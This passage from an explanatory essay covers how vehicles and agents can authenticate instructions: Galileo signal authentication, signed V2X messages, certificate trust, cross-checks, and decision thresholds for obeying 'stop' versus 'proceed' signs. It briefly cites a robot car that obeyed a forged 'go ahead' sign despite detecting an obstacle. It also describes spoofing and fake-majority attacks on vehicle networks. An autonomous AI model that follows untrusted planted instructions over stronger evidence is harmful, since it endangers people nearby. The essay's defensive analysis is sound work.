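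A second service will authenticate the ranging signal, which receivers use to measure their distance to each satellite. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* (2025) explains that the satellites will encrypt this signal. Users will download pieces of its code in locked files, and the satellites will broadcast the keys to these files only when it is too late to use the code to fake the original signal. On September 16, 2026, receivers in Norway and the Netherlands computed their positions this way for the first time outside the laboratory, using five satellites. ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* (2026) puts the service's validation in 2027, so it isn't yet available for general use.

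### Signed warnings between cars and roads

Connected vehicles broadcast their position, speed and braking ten times a second, and roadside units broadcast hazards and the state of traffic lights. In Europe, these messages are simple Wi-Fi packets. Misell (2026) points out in *All Cars Are Broadcasting* that anyone with an ESP32, a cheap wireless chip, can send them. Receivers therefore have to rely on signatures.

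Medam (2026) explains in *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* that a device that isn't enrolled in the system can't produce messages that pass the signature check, and that timestamps and expiring certificates help catch replays. But a hacked car with valid credentials can still sign false reports, and so can a car with tampered sensors.

Penalizing such senders conflicts with privacy. If every car signed its messages with one permanent key, anyone with a receiver could track it, so cars use temporary certificates under changing pseudonyms. *Towards a Zero Trust Decentralized Identity Management System for Secure Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) notes that regulators and investigators often still need a way to trace the sender. The conflict should be much milder for roadside units, because a road authority doesn't need to hide where its equipment is.

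The same paper calls frequent updates to lists of revoked certificates impractical for moving vehicles. An alternative is to make certificates expire quickly. *CATS* (2025), a proposed security framework, limits the certificates that cars use for signing to 24 hours. A thief could then misuse a stolen certificate for at most a day, unless they could also get new ones.

All of this assumes that the right organizations issue the certificates. European vehicles should accept certificates from the organizations on a central list. Misell promises in the abstract to show listeners how to get their own certificate authority onto that list. Laskov's short summary of the talk, *Security analysis & insights into C-ITS standard* (2026), calls the organizations that establish trust the weakest link. 5GAA's *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* (2025) found no common policy for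 certificate issuers in the United States and Canada.

These systems were in use in 2026, but only sparsely. A Toyota engineer quoted by Traffic Technology Today counted 2.5 million equipped vehicles and about 3,000 roadside units in Europe. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), its 2019 rules for such systems never entered into force because the Parliament and the Council objected. In April 2026 the Commission was still working out the scope of new rules.

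According to the Chinese newspaper report *未来车辆将被强制安装C-V2X？* (范, 2026), China had more than 11,000 roadside units by early 2026, but only 4% of new passenger cars had C-V2X equipment in the first half of the year. An unnamed industry source told the newspaper that work on a mandatory standard had begun. In the United States, a $60 million federal program was still demonstrating that its three sites were ready.

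Low coverage limits what a receiver can learn. If 4% of cars were equipped, only one random pair in 625 could exchange warnings. Where most roads have no roadside unit, the lack of a signed message gives a driver little reason to doubt a paper "Road closed" sign.

### Checking the instruction against something else

A reader can also check an instruction against a source that its author doesn't control. Suppose the road authority publishes closures online, using its own reports and not the notices. If its data include 90% of real closures and wrongly list the bridge as closed on 1% of the days when it is open, a matching entry raises the probability that the bridge is closed from 14%, the figure for an unsigned notice, to 94%. A missing entry lowers it to less than 2%. If the data include only 30% of closures, a missing entry lowers it only to 10%, and the walker should still take a harmless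 detour.

The European Commission's *Analysis of the Member States' 2025 ITS reports* (2026) says that most countries reported broad availability of road closure data for the main European network, but a few had none. For bridges, Austria published permanent access conditions but not temporary restrictions. A map based on such data shows a bridge as open whether or not a flood has just closed it, so it gives a driver no reason to doubt a closure notice.

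A vehicle's own sensors are harder for a distant forger to influence. Medam proposes comparing a car's claimed position with what the receiving vehicle's cameras, radar and laser scanners detect. But messages are most valuable when sensors can't see the danger. The US Department of Transportation's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone* (2026) describes a Texas demonstration in which the roadside system kept sending the state of the traffic lights in rain so heavy that drivers could barely see them. A car that waited for its camera to confirm a red light would lose much of the benefit.

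*CATS* instead compares a vehicle's data with what other vehicles report and rejects the minority. That should catch a single faulty sensor, but it would also reject a correct warning from the first driver to reach black ice. An attacker could also create a false majority by inventing dozens of cars and sending all their reports.

Calling the authority avoids some of these problems, provided the reader doesn't use a phone number printed on the suspicious sign. Suppose a walker sees an unsigned notice, and obeying a false one would mean a loss of 1. By the earlier formula for the value of a check, a call that settles the matter is worth 0.9 to her, so she may as well take the detour. If the loss would be 50, the call is worth 2.8 for an unsigned notice and 2.9 for a signed one. It helps with the unsigned notice because it can confirm a true warning that she would have ignored, and with the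 signed one because it can expose a forgery that she would have obeyed.

A car that receives an emergency-braking message has about a tenth of a second to react, so there is no time for a person to verify it. Medam suggests that the car decide within 10 milliseconds whether to accept the message, drop it, set it aside or send it to a roadside computer to be checked. When in doubt, the car should send it to the roadside computer, because discarding a real warning is also a safety failure. Medam presents this design without experiments, and it needs a roadside computer nearby.

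### Why "stop" and "proceed" need different thresholds

Obeying a false "stop" usually wastes time, while obeying a false "proceed" can lead the reader into danger. Suppose again that a missing bridge harms the walker 20 times as much as a needless detour. She should heed "Bridge out" if it is more than 4.8% likely to be true, but rely on "Bridge safe, go ahead" only if it is more than 95% likely to be true.

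On an ordinary day the bridge is 98% likely to be safe, so she would cross without any sign. A "go ahead" sign matters only when she has a reason to hesitate. If she has just read an unsigned warning, a "Bridge repaired" note should persuade her to cross only if such notes are at least 3.3 times as common when the bridge is intact as when it is out. If the warning was signed, they must be more than 300 times as common. An unsigned note is very unlikely to be that reliable, so she shouldn't trust one over a signed closure. The robot car made the same kind of mistake, trusting a weak sign over stronger evidence, when it detected an obstacle and still obeyed a "go ahead" sign.

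An agent still shouldn't stop whenever anyone tells it to. A car that brakes hard on a motorway because of a false warning may cause a crash. If delivery robots stopped for every handwritten note, anyone could use them to block a street. Even when a false warning lowers the payoff by only 1, the walker at the fork should start ignoring unsigned notices once false ones appear on more than 16% of good days.

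Some instructions also combine a warning with a direction, and a reader can act on the warning alone. Suppose the walker finds an unsigned notice that reads "Bridge out, take the left track", and the left track is the dangerous one. Following the notice loses her 40 on average. But if she turns back, she saves 20 when the bridge is out and loses only, say, 2 when it isn't, which leaves her 1.1 better off on average than ignoring the notice. Similarly, a car that gets a doubtful braking message can ease off the accelerator and wait a tenth of a second for the next one.
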